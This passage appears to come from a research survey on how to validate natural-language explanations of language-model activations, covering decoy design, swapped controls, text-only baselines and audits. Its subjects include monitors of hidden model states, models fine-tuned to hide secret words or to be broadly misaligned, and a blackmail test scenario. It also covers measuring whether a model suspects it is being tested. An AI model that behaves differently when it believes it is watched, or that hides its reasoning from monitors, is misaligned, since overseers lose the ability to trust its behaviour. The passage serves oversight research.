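The original test had missed these faults because its decoys were too easy. It used ten text excerpts, five on which the neuron responded most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. To expose this, at least one of the five random excerpts has to contain "2001". If a fraction $q$ of all excerpts do, the probability is

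$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the test has about a 0.5% chance of including such an excerpt. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoid this by choosing phrases from the label, so about half of the test sentences for this label would contain "2001".

Among the 300 labels, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a very high score on easy decoys is no reason to expect a better result on hard ones. The original score could still be useful, since all 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1 on it, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

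Vague wording was a problem here too. Huang and colleagues note that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the first and last years, so "the explanations often need their own explanations". They dropped ambiguous sentences from the test. This prevents ambiguity from distorting the scores, but it is lenient towards vague labels, because the vaguer a label is, the fewer sentences can count against it.

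Later work on sparse autoencoder features had the opposite problem, a decoy that was too similar to the real examples. When Paulo and Belrose's odd text out activated the same feature as the other four, their language model did worse than guessing.

### How close the decoys should be

The same explanations can look good or bad depending on which wrong alternatives the grader must reject. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found that monitors matched explanations to conversations fairly well, but did badly when the false explanations differed from the true ones in only one or two claims. Researchers who had run only the first test would have recommended the tool for tasks that require finer distinctions than it supports.

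Running only the second would also have been misleading. Suppose a verbalizer reliably conveys that a model is uncertain but never what it is uncertain about. If each minimal pair contrasts doubt about a carried digit with doubt about a minus sign, graders will be right half the time, the same as guessing. The researchers might conclude that the explanations are worthless, even though they would help someone who only needs to know when to check the model's work.

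Close decoys also require more data. If graders choose between two options and their true success rate is 60%, researchers need about 200 independent questions for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing at the usual 0.05 threshold. With 20 questions, they would usually fail to detect the difference.

Researchers should use decoys at several distances from the true case and report each score separately, because a single average hides the differences between them. If graders are always right against random cases and right half the time against minimal pairs, an even mixture gives 75%, which looks like a moderately good tool. The separate scores show that the explanations convey the topic and nothing finer. Researchers should also choose the closest decoys to suit the intended use. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is considering sabotage or rejecting it needs decoys that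 differ from the true case only in that respect.

Graders can also spot a decoy from how it is written. When two judges later examined Sundberg's materials, they counted five favourable statements for every unfavourable one in the interpretations that people accepted most, compared with two to one in those they accepted least. People also tended to accept the shorter interpretations. Someone could therefore have chosen between a real interpretation and a fake by tone or length, without comparing either with their own personality. The inverted profiles in Greene's experiments may have had a similar flaw, since the opposite of an ordinary person's scores could look odd to anyone.

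Language models can easily write decoys in bulk, but their style can make this problem worse. NLA explanations are full of quotations, names and half-finished phrases. A decoy that a chat model writes from scratch will probably be tidier, and a grader can learn to pick the messy option every time. Lek and colleagues avoid this by drawing their hard negatives from real explanations that the same verbalizer produced for other texts. That isn't possible for a generic decoy, but researchers can have one language model rewrite every option, including the real one, in the same style and at the same length. They then need to check that the rewriting hasn't removed the details under test.

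Edited cases have the same weakness. If a language model changes one fact in a transcript to create a minimal pair, it may leave a later sentence that no longer makes sense, and the grader can spot the edited version from that sentence alone.

Researchers can test for such cues by showing a separate group of graders the options without the item they are supposed to match. If the task is to pick the explanation that belongs to a transcript, these graders see only the explanations and should do no better than chance. If they pick the real explanation from two options 70% of the time, a score of 70% in the full test is no evidence that the explanation fits the transcript.

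## Measuring how often a claim would be true anyway

In a swapped control, the grader judges each claim against the case it was written about and against other cases picked at random, and the researcher compares how often the grader accepts claims in each condition. Unlike a matching test, this control can test an explanation claim by claim, and it needs no specially chosen decoys.

### Two acceptance rates

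Each claim is about a single case, so the rates have to be estimated from many cases. Suppose an activation oracle answers "the model is uncertain about its calculation" for 100 transcripts of a model doing arithmetic, and the grader accepts the sentence for 90 of them. The researcher then pairs the same sentence with 100 arithmetic transcripts for which the oracle gave a different answer, and the grader accepts it for 85.

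Now take a more specific claim, that the model doubts whether it carried a digit correctly. The grader might accept this for only 40% of its own transcripts, but for just 2% of the others. If $r_{\text{own}}$ and $r_{\text{swap}}$ are the two acceptance rates, then

$$\text{information when accepted} = \log_2\frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{swap}}}$$

The unit is the bit, which is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

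| Claim | Accepted for own cases | Accepted for other cases | Ratio | Bits when accepted | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Specific | 40% | 2% | 20 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The last column averages over all of a claim's own cases, and those where the grader rejects the claim count against it. The grader rejects the specific claim more than half the time, but that claim is still much more useful than the other.

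The ratio measures how much a grader's acceptance should change our confidence that a claim belongs to a transcript. If only one of ten transcripts belongs to the claim, a transcript picked at random has a 10% chance of being the right one. That chance rises to 10.5% if the grader accepts the vague claim for the transcript, and to 69% if the grader accepts the specific claim.

The grader shouldn't know which pairs are genuine, or they may judge the swapped ones more strictly. Measuring a low rate accurately takes many swaps. If the grader accepts a claim for none of 50 other cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so it is better to pool many claims of the same kind than to calculate a ratio for each one.

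Clinical psychologists faced a similar problem with their tests. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They found this difficult or impossible to evaluate for most tests in the clinical literature.

A verbalizer can fail this standard while looking accurate. Suppose a model has real doubts in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and the explanations mention doubt in 80% of those and in 10% of the rest. Then 40 mentions are correct and 95 are false, so only 30% of the mentions are correct. An auditor who believed the explanations would judge 895 transcripts correctly, while one who assumed the model never had doubts would judge 950 correctly. The verbalizer could still be worth using, because a transcript whose explanation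 mentions doubt is about six times as likely as the average transcript to contain real doubt, but the auditor would have to check each transcript it flagged.

### Secret words in the wrong explanations

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a swapped control that needs no grader. They took 20 versions of each of four open models. Each version had learned to play Taboo with its own secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf". The prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking for a short story, and never mentioned the secret word. At each token, the researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo version's, gave the difference to an NLA and sampled four explanations. A program counted a hit if any of the four contained the secret word.

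The program also searched each version's explanations for the other versions' secret words. Most words appeared much more often for the right version than for the wrong ones, which is good evidence that the NLA was detecting what each version had learned. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song". The Qwen2.5-7B version whose secret word was "book" had a high hit rate, but the word also came up for 40% of the activation differences from the other versions. Part of the reason is that each difference had four sampled explanations, and the word counted as a hit if it appeared in any of them. If the samples were independent, a word that appears in 12% of single explanations would produce a hit for 40% of the differences.

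The same control helped when Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the NLA further with a bonus for naming the secret word, because the bonus could have taught it to mention more everyday objects in general. On seven Qwen versions held out of training, the NLA's mentions of the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of each wrong word mostly stayed below 2%. This pattern is close to that of the specific claim in the table. For Gemma-3-12B, mentions of the right word rose much less, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

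### What a score has to beat

Researchers can also keep the claims fixed and swap the evidence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* does this with its monitors, which rank a true account of a conversation against false versions. A monitor that guesses should, on average, rank the true account above half of the false ones, for a score of 0.5. But the false accounts are edited copies, and the edits are sometimes noticeable. For example, one true account says a user is creating a "reality-shifting adventure", and a false version changes this to a time-traveling adventure. Someone who has never seen the conversation might still guess which wording is the original.

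To measure how much such cues help, each monitor ranks the same accounts again using evidence from a different conversation. This gives a floor, and the gain is how far the right evidence takes the monitor from the floor to a perfect score:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A language model that read the NLA explanations for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.615, with a floor of 0.563, so the gain was 12%. More than half of its advantage over guessing came from the accounts. Another monitor used an NLA's reconstructor to compare explanations with accounts. After a language model reworded the true accounts, this monitor scored 0.721, the highest of any monitor that didn't read the transcript. But its floor was 0.699, so the explanations contributed almost nothing. Dingeto sets a similar floor for reconstruction scores, using the average similarity between rebuilt activations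 and mismatched original activations.

An explanation of a different conversation may mislead a monitor instead of just leaving it uninformed, which lowers the floor and makes the gain look larger. This may have happened here, since one floor was 0.323, well below chance. Each monitor also had only one swap per conversation, so the reported margins of error leave out the variation due to which explanation was swapped in. It would be better to use several random swaps and to include a condition with no explanation.

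A swap can also remove too much information. In another experiment from the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and monitors had to judge whether the hint had caused the answer. Asking the model the same question without the hint gave the correct judgement. The hints that changed its answer all pointed to wrong options, while the others pointed to the answer it would have given anyway, which was usually right. Someone who knew the subject could therefore score 0.82 by blaming the hint whenever the hint was wrong, without knowing anything about the model. Swapping the explanation doesn't expose this shortcut, because the monitor loses the question too. Comparing only cases in which the hint was wrong, whether or not it had caused the answer, removed the shortcut. Monitors then recovered little from the explanations,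 although a simple probe could find the hint's influence in the activation.

### Fifty chances to find a hit

When any of 50 explanations can mark a transcript, even a grader that wrongly flags only 0.1% of explanations will mark

$$1-(1-0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts by mistake. With 500 explanations per transcript, the figure would be 39%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. If they cluster in a few transcripts, the grader will mark fewer.

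Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an any-of-50 rule to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning in this transcript never mentioned a test, but one of the explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

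The researchers used their hand-checked model grader to apply the rule to transcripts from seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. For comparison, they did the same with coding sessions inside Anthropic, ordinary user conversations, and conversations flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The flagged conversations are a harder comparison because they can resemble alignment tests.

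The grader marked 4% of coding sessions, which the researchers treated as a rough noise floor. It marked more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The blackmail test was the only one where the model did so in more than 5% of transcripts.

The comparison conversations had to be scored by the same rule, because any-of-50 rates mean little by themselves. A false alarm in one explanation out of a thousand would be enough to produce a 5% rate. But 50 coding sessions are too few to estimate the floor precisely. With 2 marked out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a test with a 6% rate would be hard to tell from ordinary coding, while one with a 40% rate would clearly differ.

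The rule can also miss things. In the blackmail test, the explanations indicated suspicion less often than the model's own text did. The responses are thousands of tokens long and a remark about a test takes up only a few, so a random sample of 50 tokens will often miss it. But even the explanations from right next to such a remark didn't mention a test.

### Suspecting a test or noticing an artificial prompt

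Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried to make the model more or less suspicious, to see whether the measure would change too. One method was steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. They computed this list from the difference between activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations for a matched prompt without that statement. In all six tests, adding the list raised the share of marked transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share, even in tests of general knowledge and science in which the model never mentioned being tested.

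The other method was to have Claude rewrite the user's messages in eleven tests to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was. The share of marked transcripts was the same or lower in all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

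Šekrst and Geld object that these results don't show that the model believed it was being tested. They accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that a state that responded only to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would do the same.

The objection is strong against the rewritten prompts. The chemistry message is less like a test than the original question, but it also has no lettered options, so a state that responded only to the format would weaken too. Formatting is a less likely explanation for the steering results, because steering doesn't change the text. But the researchers added the steering numbers at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. An NLA that can report the concepts in an activation should mention tests once the researchers have added the concept of a test, whatever the model believes.

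Varying a message's format and purpose separately would help. A student could paste in an old exam question with lettered options and ask for help with revision. A casual message could come with instructions saying it is part of a benchmark. If the explanations mention tests for the student's message but not for the casual one, the measure depends on the format.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and use the measure only to compare tests or conditions, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. In their view, the measure has advantages over asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, because the model might work that out only when asked, or might lie. The comparisons would have some value even if Šekrst and Geld are right, since a model could behave differently on artificial prompts without having any belief about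 them.

### When repetition counts as evidence

Anthropic's researchers give more weight to claims that recur in the explanations of several tokens. An auditor can also sample several answers about the same activations and keep only those that agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Taboo task. Without filtering, the oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. When items were kept only if at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, 19.4% of the items remained, and 94.3% of the answers to those were right.

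That is a large gain in reliability for a simple method, but the filter also discards many correct answers. Out of 1,000 items, it would keep about 194 and get 183 of them right, while the unfiltered oracle would get about 466 right. The filter would suit an auditor who can tolerate missing things but not being wrong, though it might not suit one searching for a rare danger.

Agreement measures how consistently a verbalizer gives an answer, not whether the activation caused it. Suppose an oracle answers "book" in nine of ten samples for one model and in eight of ten for most other models. For another model, it answers "leaf" in five of ten samples, and it never gives that answer elsewhere. The filter would keep "book" and discard "leaf", although "leaf" is much better evidence. One oracle gave the same number for every arithmetic problem, and such an oracle would pass any test of agreement.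 Bauer and colleagues could measure how often the agreed answers were right because they knew the secret words. In a real audit, the researcher doesn't know the right answer and would have to check how often the same answer comes up for other activations.

Stock phrases can hide real findings as well as create false ones. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also studied versions of Qwen that had become broadly misaligned from training on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent read the NLA's explanations and tried to work out what the training had done. The explanations usually opened with a label for the genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing. Because the labels appeared almost everywhere and the subject only in some explanations, the agent took the labels as the main finding. For the model trained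 on risky financial advice, its reports averaged 2.93 out of 5, compared with 4.73 when it used an activation oracle. Looking for recurring themes, as Anthropic advises, misled this agent. Explanations of the original model's activations would have been a useful comparison, because phrases common in both sets probably belong to the NLA's style.

Bauer and colleagues built a related check, a "swap test", into an oracle's training. They rewarded the oracle partly for changing its answer when the activations came from a meaningfully different context. They also rewarded answers for being specific, informative and not obviously wrong. This training improved some results and worsened others, and the researchers weren't confident that the new oracle was more useful. The swap test would catch a stock answer, but an oracle that answered at random would pass it, so it can't replace a check on accuracy.

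### Oracles that usually answer "No"

Yes/no questions make stock answers easy to see. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. In a test of whether the model was being sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear), the original activation oracle had an accuracy of 0.50. Although this looks like guessing, Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle leaned more strongly towards "Yes" in the sycophantic cases.

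They measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the oracle's probability of "Yes" is 0.4 and 0.3 for two sycophantic replies, and 0.2 and 0.1 for two honest ones. Its answer is "No" all four times, so its accuracy is 0.5, but its AUC is 1 because both sycophantic replies score higher than both honest ones. On the real task, the AUC was 0.83.

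The oracle had therefore extracted a good deal of information from the activations that its answers didn't show. The earlier finding that oracles do little better than chance on such tasks was largely due to the cutoff they use between "Yes" and "No". An auditor who reads only the answers still sees "No" in every case. To choose a better cutoff, the auditor needs the underlying probabilities and some cases with known answers.

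An oracle can also score well by always giving the same answer. If only 10% of replies are sycophantic, an oracle that always answers "No" is right 90% of the time. AObench, Bauer and colleagues' set of eleven tests, adjusts scores for chance so that guessing earns about 0. The original oracle recipe scored 0.244 overall, and their improved version scored 0.435. Of the changes they made, adding training questions about the model's later reasoning helped most.

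On the AObench test of whether answers are specific to the problem, the original recipe scored 0.076 after the adjustment and the improved one scored 0.205, so many answers may still fit other problems. The new questions also increased the measured rate of hallucinations at first, which the researchers think happened because specific answers can be shown to be wrong in ways that vague ones can't. Later changes to the recipe more than reversed this increase. The researchers warn that language models are noisy judges of open-ended answers and that several of the scores depend on how the prompt is worded.

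### Explanations of untrained networks

Another control keeps the case the same and replaces the model with a network that has learned nothing. If explanations score just as well for that network, the score can't be evidence that they describe something the original model learned. Šekrst and Geld cite Adebayo and colleagues, who made this argument in a 2018 study about methods whose output stays the same after a model's weights are randomised.

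Heap, Lawson and colleagues tried this with feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, and on copies with the learned weights replaced by random numbers. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read passages with certain words marked, and judged from the label whether those words activated the feature.

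For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained model. For the smallest models, labels for the random copies scored worse. The scoring could still detect a complete lack of structure. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that even repeated words had different inputs, the scores fell almost to chance.

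The labels for the random networks may have been accurate. Even with random weights, a network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a feature can respond to a single word and have a correct label. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few words at every layer, while features in the trained model responded to a wider range in later layers. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the labels describe anything more abstract than the words in the input. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the related question of whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

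This control would be harder to run on a verbalizer. An NLA learns to read one model's activations, so it would probably produce nonsense if given those of a random network, and we would learn little about its ordinary explanations. Even much smaller changes can break an NLA. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that one trained for Qwen2.5-7B was no longer usable on a version of the model with extensive further training on code. A fair comparison would require training a new verbalizer for the random network, starting from a language model that can already write. If its explanations conveyed a text's topic as well as the original's, then conveying the topic wouldn't be evidence that a verbalizer had read anything the trained model had learned.

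For an audit, the best comparison is often a closely related model that lacks the property in question. If explanations of a suspect model mention a hidden motive, the auditor can run the same prompts through the version from before the suspect training and count how often explanations of that version mention the motive.

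## Testing whether the explanation needed the activations

Suppose a target model reads "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891", and an activation oracle answers "Poland" when asked where the person was born. The answer is specific and true, and a grader could match it to the right text. But the oracle may have recovered only Curie's name from the activation and supplied her birthplace from its own memory. In that case, it would have given the same answer even if the target model had never learned where she was born.

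The verbalizer can take two shortcuts. It can answer by recovering the nearby input text from an activation, without reporting anything further about the model's state, which is called text inversion. It can also draw on its own knowledge, since it is a language model too. Blinded matching and swapped controls can miss both shortcuts, because a recovered name differs from case to case just as a real finding would.

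An activation $h$ depends on only two things, the text so far, $x$, and the model's weights, $\theta$:

$$h = f_\theta(x)$$

Anyone with the text and the weights could in principle work out everything the activation contains. An explanation can still add information that depends on these particular weights, such as a secret the model learned in training, or that the text implies but its reader fails to notice.

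### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the usual tests of verbalizers require activations. In these tests, the target model reads about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name a related fact, such as the currency. The tests covered six kinds of fact, including which sport an athlete plays and which company makes a product.

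They tested Patchscopes with a single activation, and LIT, the training method from the LatentQA work, with the activations of every token at one layer. For the text-only baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the input text and the question. The average scores were:

| | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

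LIT beat the baseline on some kinds of fact. On Llama 3 it named the athlete's sport 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the baseline, which worked from the text. But an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which favours a verbalizer trained to answer briefly over an ordinary model that gives longer answers.

LIT was not given the text, so it must have got the subject from the activations. But these scores show that a high score on this test is no evidence that LIT had anything beyond the subject's name and some general knowledge.

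Li and colleagues tested whether activations hold enough of the text for this by training separate models to rebuild the input from activations at layer 15. They scored the results with BLEU, which compares short runs of words and gives 100 for a perfect copy. With the activations of every token, the rebuilt text scored about 95. With only one activation, it scored between 6 and 13 for Llama 3, but often kept the structure of the sentence. In one phrase about a release in the United States, the date changed from May 2, 2003 to September 23, 2003.

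An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. It averaged 0.64 when the text was rebuilt from all the activations, the same as LIT, and about 0.3 at best when it was rebuilt from one activation, somewhat below Patchscopes. However, a Patchscopes answer is counted as correct if it appears after inserting the activation at any of the model's 32 layers. When Li and colleagues allowed only one insertion, the Patchscopes average fell to about 0.1.

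Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, turned this two-step procedure into a tool. One model rebuilds the text from the last token's activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions using only the rebuilt text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tool scored 0.61 on questions about the gist and details of short texts, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method and 0.42 for an activation oracle. The margin may overstate the tool's advantage, because the language model that scored the test had also supplied the rewards in training.

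The design also lets a person read the intermediate text. If the text mentions Marie Curie but not Poland, then "Poland" came from the model that answered the question. An oracle that goes straight from activation to answer produces no intermediate text to check.

NLAs can copy their input too. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a version that reads 12 neighbouring activations at once. The longest run of tokens its explanations shared with the source text averaged 11.2, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA.

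### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

A better test uses facts that only the target model was trained on. Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained target models on their biographies. In one version, the attributes suited the person's name, so a verbalizer could guess them from the name. In a second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third, they made up the attributes as well as the people.

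For Llama 3, LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes suited the names, 3% when they were shuffled, and never when they were made up. When given activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer produced answers that matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, apparently because its answers were based on the names.

The verbalizer failed completely on made-up attributes, but the test was hard. It had to produce answers it had never seen, using activations from only the first 15 of 32 layers, and a model may not have finished recalling a fact by that point.

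The reverse experiment is more damaging. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts as well, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. LIT's accuracy averaged 0.24 over the six attributes when both models had been trained on the facts, and 0.27 when only the verbalizer had. Lucky guesses probably account for part of both figures, but a verbalizer that was reporting what the target had learned should have done much worse when the target had not been trained on the facts.

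NLAs have passed a test of the same kind. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used Taboo versions of four open models, each with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as its secret word. They applied the original models' NLAs unchanged. Every version of a model got the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. The explanations named the version's own word at 12% to 25% of prompt positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

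Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time and only the target's weights differed. The task was easier than naming made-up attributes in one respect, since the word "moon" is already in every verbalizer's vocabulary. An NLA can evidently report something a target has learned, at least when the NLA already has a word for it.

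### Same tokens, different state

Researchers can also keep the weights the same and change what the model read earlier. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test with 25 pairs of problems for Qwen3-32B. In one pair, the first problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the second gave only the floor area. The researchers picked 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

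| What the model had read | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete problem, model reasoning in its own words | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, with the tested words copied from the complete one | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, whether or not the problem was complete. It never identified what was missing, and it falsely reported missing information in some complete problems. The difference behind the 78% disappeared once the words were the same, so that figure does not show that the oracle was sensitive to the model's confusion.

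The test assumes that the model was still confused while the researchers forced it to continue with someone else's words. A probe trained to tell the two conditions apart would show whether the activations at those tokens differed detectably. Without that probe, we can't rule out that the oracle may have missed a difference because it was very small.

In an arithmetic test, the researchers asked the oracle which number the model was about to give, before the model had written any of its answer. Text inversion doesn't help here because the number isn't in the text. The oracle answered "the number 10" for problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When the question was worded differently, it usually answered "value of 12". The researchers didn't check whether the right number was high on the oracle's list of candidates, but a user sees only the answer.

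The researchers also asked the oracle why the model was about to stop and reconsider, at 2,300 points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. This filter is strict because the oracle may have read the reason from the activations even in the removed cases.

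For a more direct check, they took cases the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, while keeping the tokens under test the same. In one case, the original reasoning used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed from describing the use of algebraic identities to describing doubt about the result "beyond the last digit".

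This apparent success may be text inversion, because the words "units digit" came just before the tested tokens. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 edited cases, and each time it repeated a keyword from the text just before those tokens. Keeping the tested tokens the same therefore doesn't rule out text inversion, since their activations also carry information about earlier words.

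### Running the oracle without activations

The simplest control is to ask the oracle the same question without inserting any activations. The same researchers tried this on Qwen models, which withhold facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors. They asked the oracle three questions on each of three subjects to test whether it would detect that the model was hiding something. It did for 5 of the 9 questions with activations and for 7 without them. An ordinary Qwen model that read the conversation also detected this for 5.

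Nine questions are too few to show that giving the oracle activations made it worse. But its correct answers clearly didn't depend on the activations. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it already knew the censored facts, and its training seems to have made it more willing to discuss them.

An oracle given no activations is also in an unfamiliar situation, because it always received some during training. Its answers may become strange for that reason alone, which would make the activations look more useful than they are. Giving the oracle activations from another case avoids this problem.

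### Evidence that oracles read more than text

When the researchers offered the oracle four possible reasons for a change in the model's reasoning, it chose correctly 66% of the time. A language model that saw only the tested tokens, such as "Wait", scored 47%. But the test had only 15 questions, so the oracle got about three more right. The language model also lacked the earlier text, which the oracle could partly recover.

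The most convincing success involved steering. The researchers added a pirate concept to the model's activations, so weakly that its reply to a question about its day barely changed. A language model that read the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle described the steered model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". This shows that the oracle can detect information that isn't in the text, though a concept added at every token may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally.

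Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the negative results came from giving oracles too few activations. The reason a model reconsiders may be spread over dozens of tokens. When they asked the original oracle about cases where Qwen3-8B reconsidered, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had been given the full text, and with 50 it scored higher.

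This is a fair criticism of tests that use a handful of tokens, but it doesn't explain the oracle's failure in the arithmetic test, where the researchers also tried the activations of the whole prompt. A score of 2.10 is also still low, and more activations give the oracle more text to recover. Comparing the oracle with a reader of the full text partly controls for this text recovery, but the oracle had extensive training in answering such questions and the reader had none.

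A fairer baseline would be a second model trained like the oracle, on the same questions and answers, but given the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text-only model did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider the result strong evidence. They think that if it held up, oracles would still be useful for asking what a particular activation contains or for auditing a different model, but not for monitoring a model whose text is available.

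Their own benchmark includes a test that puts the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. Their improved oracle did significantly better on it than the original. As the edited arithmetic shows, a changed answer could still come from the earlier text, so this test works best alongside a text-only reader.

### Knowledge a model has but doesn't report

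The strongest evidence that NLA explanations can be more useful than the text comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In it, Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that help a model predict the next word but that it has little practice stating. They chose a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written (between 1700 and 1920), and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away.

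Bazzani and Mossing then asked Qwen3-8B to name each attribute, either from the document or from NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight random positions. They worded the question in 32 ways, since a poor prompt could make the model seem less capable than it was. With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, because the questions were different. Qwen can easily name the currency of the United States when asked, so the activations add nothing. It is much worse at stating a writer's native language, even though its activations seem to reflect that language.

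A stronger reader removes most of the explanations' advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone than Qwen3-8B was from the explanations. The information was in the documents, but Qwen had failed to report it. An auditor with access to Opus would do better to have it read the documents.

The result still matters, because auditors of the most capable models have no stronger reader to turn to, and they may want to know what the audited model has noticed rather than what is true. But Qwen may not have drawn the conclusion itself. The NLA's verbalizer may have learned to turn clues about style into statements such as "nineteenth-century prose" during its warm start, which used summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A twin trained on the same summaries, but given the text instead of the activations, would show how much of the gain came from this training.

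### Predicting what would change a model's behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers help auditors work out why a model did something. They used a system called CHIVE, in which a Claude model looks for odd behaviour in another model's replies, edits the prompt to find the cause, and measures how often the behaviour occurs before and after each edit.

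In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies, down from 26 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it had moved by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult a tool up to five times. The AUC over 1,294 claims about Gemma was:

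| Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and for Gemma when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the NLA, falling from 0.793 to 0.654. More tool calls and an overnight search for better prompts made no difference.

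The tools did influence Opus, sometimes improving its answer and sometimes misleading it. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations at that point were about listing famous streamers. Because the real xQc is a famous streamer, Opus accepted this explanation and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, it had leaned toward the correct prediction.

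The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found only three (0.6%) for which any explanation Opus consulted stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Vaguer hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUC by 0.001.

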